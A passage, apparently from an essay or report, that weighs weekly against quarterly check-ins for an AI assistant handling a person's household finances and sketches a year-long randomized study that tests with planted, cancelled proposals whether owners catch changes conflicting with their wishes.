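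She may also keep the review for longer. Earlier, a 2% chance of turning off the check-ins each week added up to about 65% over a year. The same chance at each of four reviews would add up to about 8%. The review is more work, so she might be more likely to turn it off, but even a 10% chance each time would add up to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

The review also has weaknesses. She might forget to mention her cousin, so the assistant should first list the people and purposes her money goes to, without the amounts. She might write something vague, such as "look after the family", which an assistant could take as support for almost anything. By the fourth review, she might paste in her previous answer. She also might not finish the review. In Yang's experiment, 61% of people sent a letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view, compared with 88% when it simply wrote the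 letter.

Petridis and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having the assistant prepare alternatives before it asks. After the owner states her priorities, it could show her two versions of the next three months, one with the gift at $100 and one at $60, and what each would do to the reserve. They haven't tested this.

The quarterly review looks better for questions about what the owner wants. It is too slow for a suspicious payment or an insurance policy about to lapse, so the assistant would still have to ask about those as they arose.

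### A study that could settle the question

An experiment would need to last at least a year to include four quarterly reviews. Participants would let an assistant manage part of their real household business. At the start, an interviewer would ask each of them about some 20 matters, such as whom they want to support and what they would never cut.

The two check-ins in the table differ in both frequency and question, so comparing only those two wouldn't show which difference mattered. Researchers should randomly assign people to five groups. Four would get check-ins, either weekly or quarterly, with either a list headed "Is everything still fine?" or a form that first asks for their priorities. The fifth would get no check-ins but could inspect the assistant's records and stop it at any time, which would test the view that being able to intervene is enough.

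Once a quarter, the assistant would propose a change that conflicted with what the person had told the interviewer. With 20 real items a week, that is one planted conflict in about 260 items, so people wouldn't learn to expect them. The change would be scheduled to take effect after the quarter ended, and the researchers would cancel it before any money moved. A person would count as catching the conflict if they refused the change or gave an answer that would lead the assistant to drop it. The researchers would randomize the order of the conflicts to keep the harder ones from clustering at the end.

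Some people would approve a conflicting proposal because they had changed their minds. To exclude these cases, researchers would ask about the same 20 matters in a second interview at the end of the year, and count a miss only where the person's wish was the same both times. They should not interview people more often, because regular questions about their wishes would work as check-ins. At both interviews, researchers should also ask people to say from memory who insures their home and how much money they give to whom, to measure whether the check-ins keep them familiar with their own affairs.

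Researchers would have to keep people in the results after they switched their check-ins off, and count the conflicts they then missed. If one check-in design caught 60% of conflicts in the last quarter and another caught 45%, a study would need about 170 people per group, or about 850 across five groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Participants would have to agree beforehand that some proposals might be tests, which would probably make every group more watchful than ordinary owners, but comparing the groups would still be informative. If catch rates fell over the year with weekly check-ins and held steady with quarterly ones, repetition would be the main problem. If asking for priorities first worked equally well at both frequencies, what a check-in asks would matter more than how often it is sent. And if people without check-ins caught as many conflicts as the other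 groups, and remembered as much about their own affairs, there would be little reason to send check-ins.
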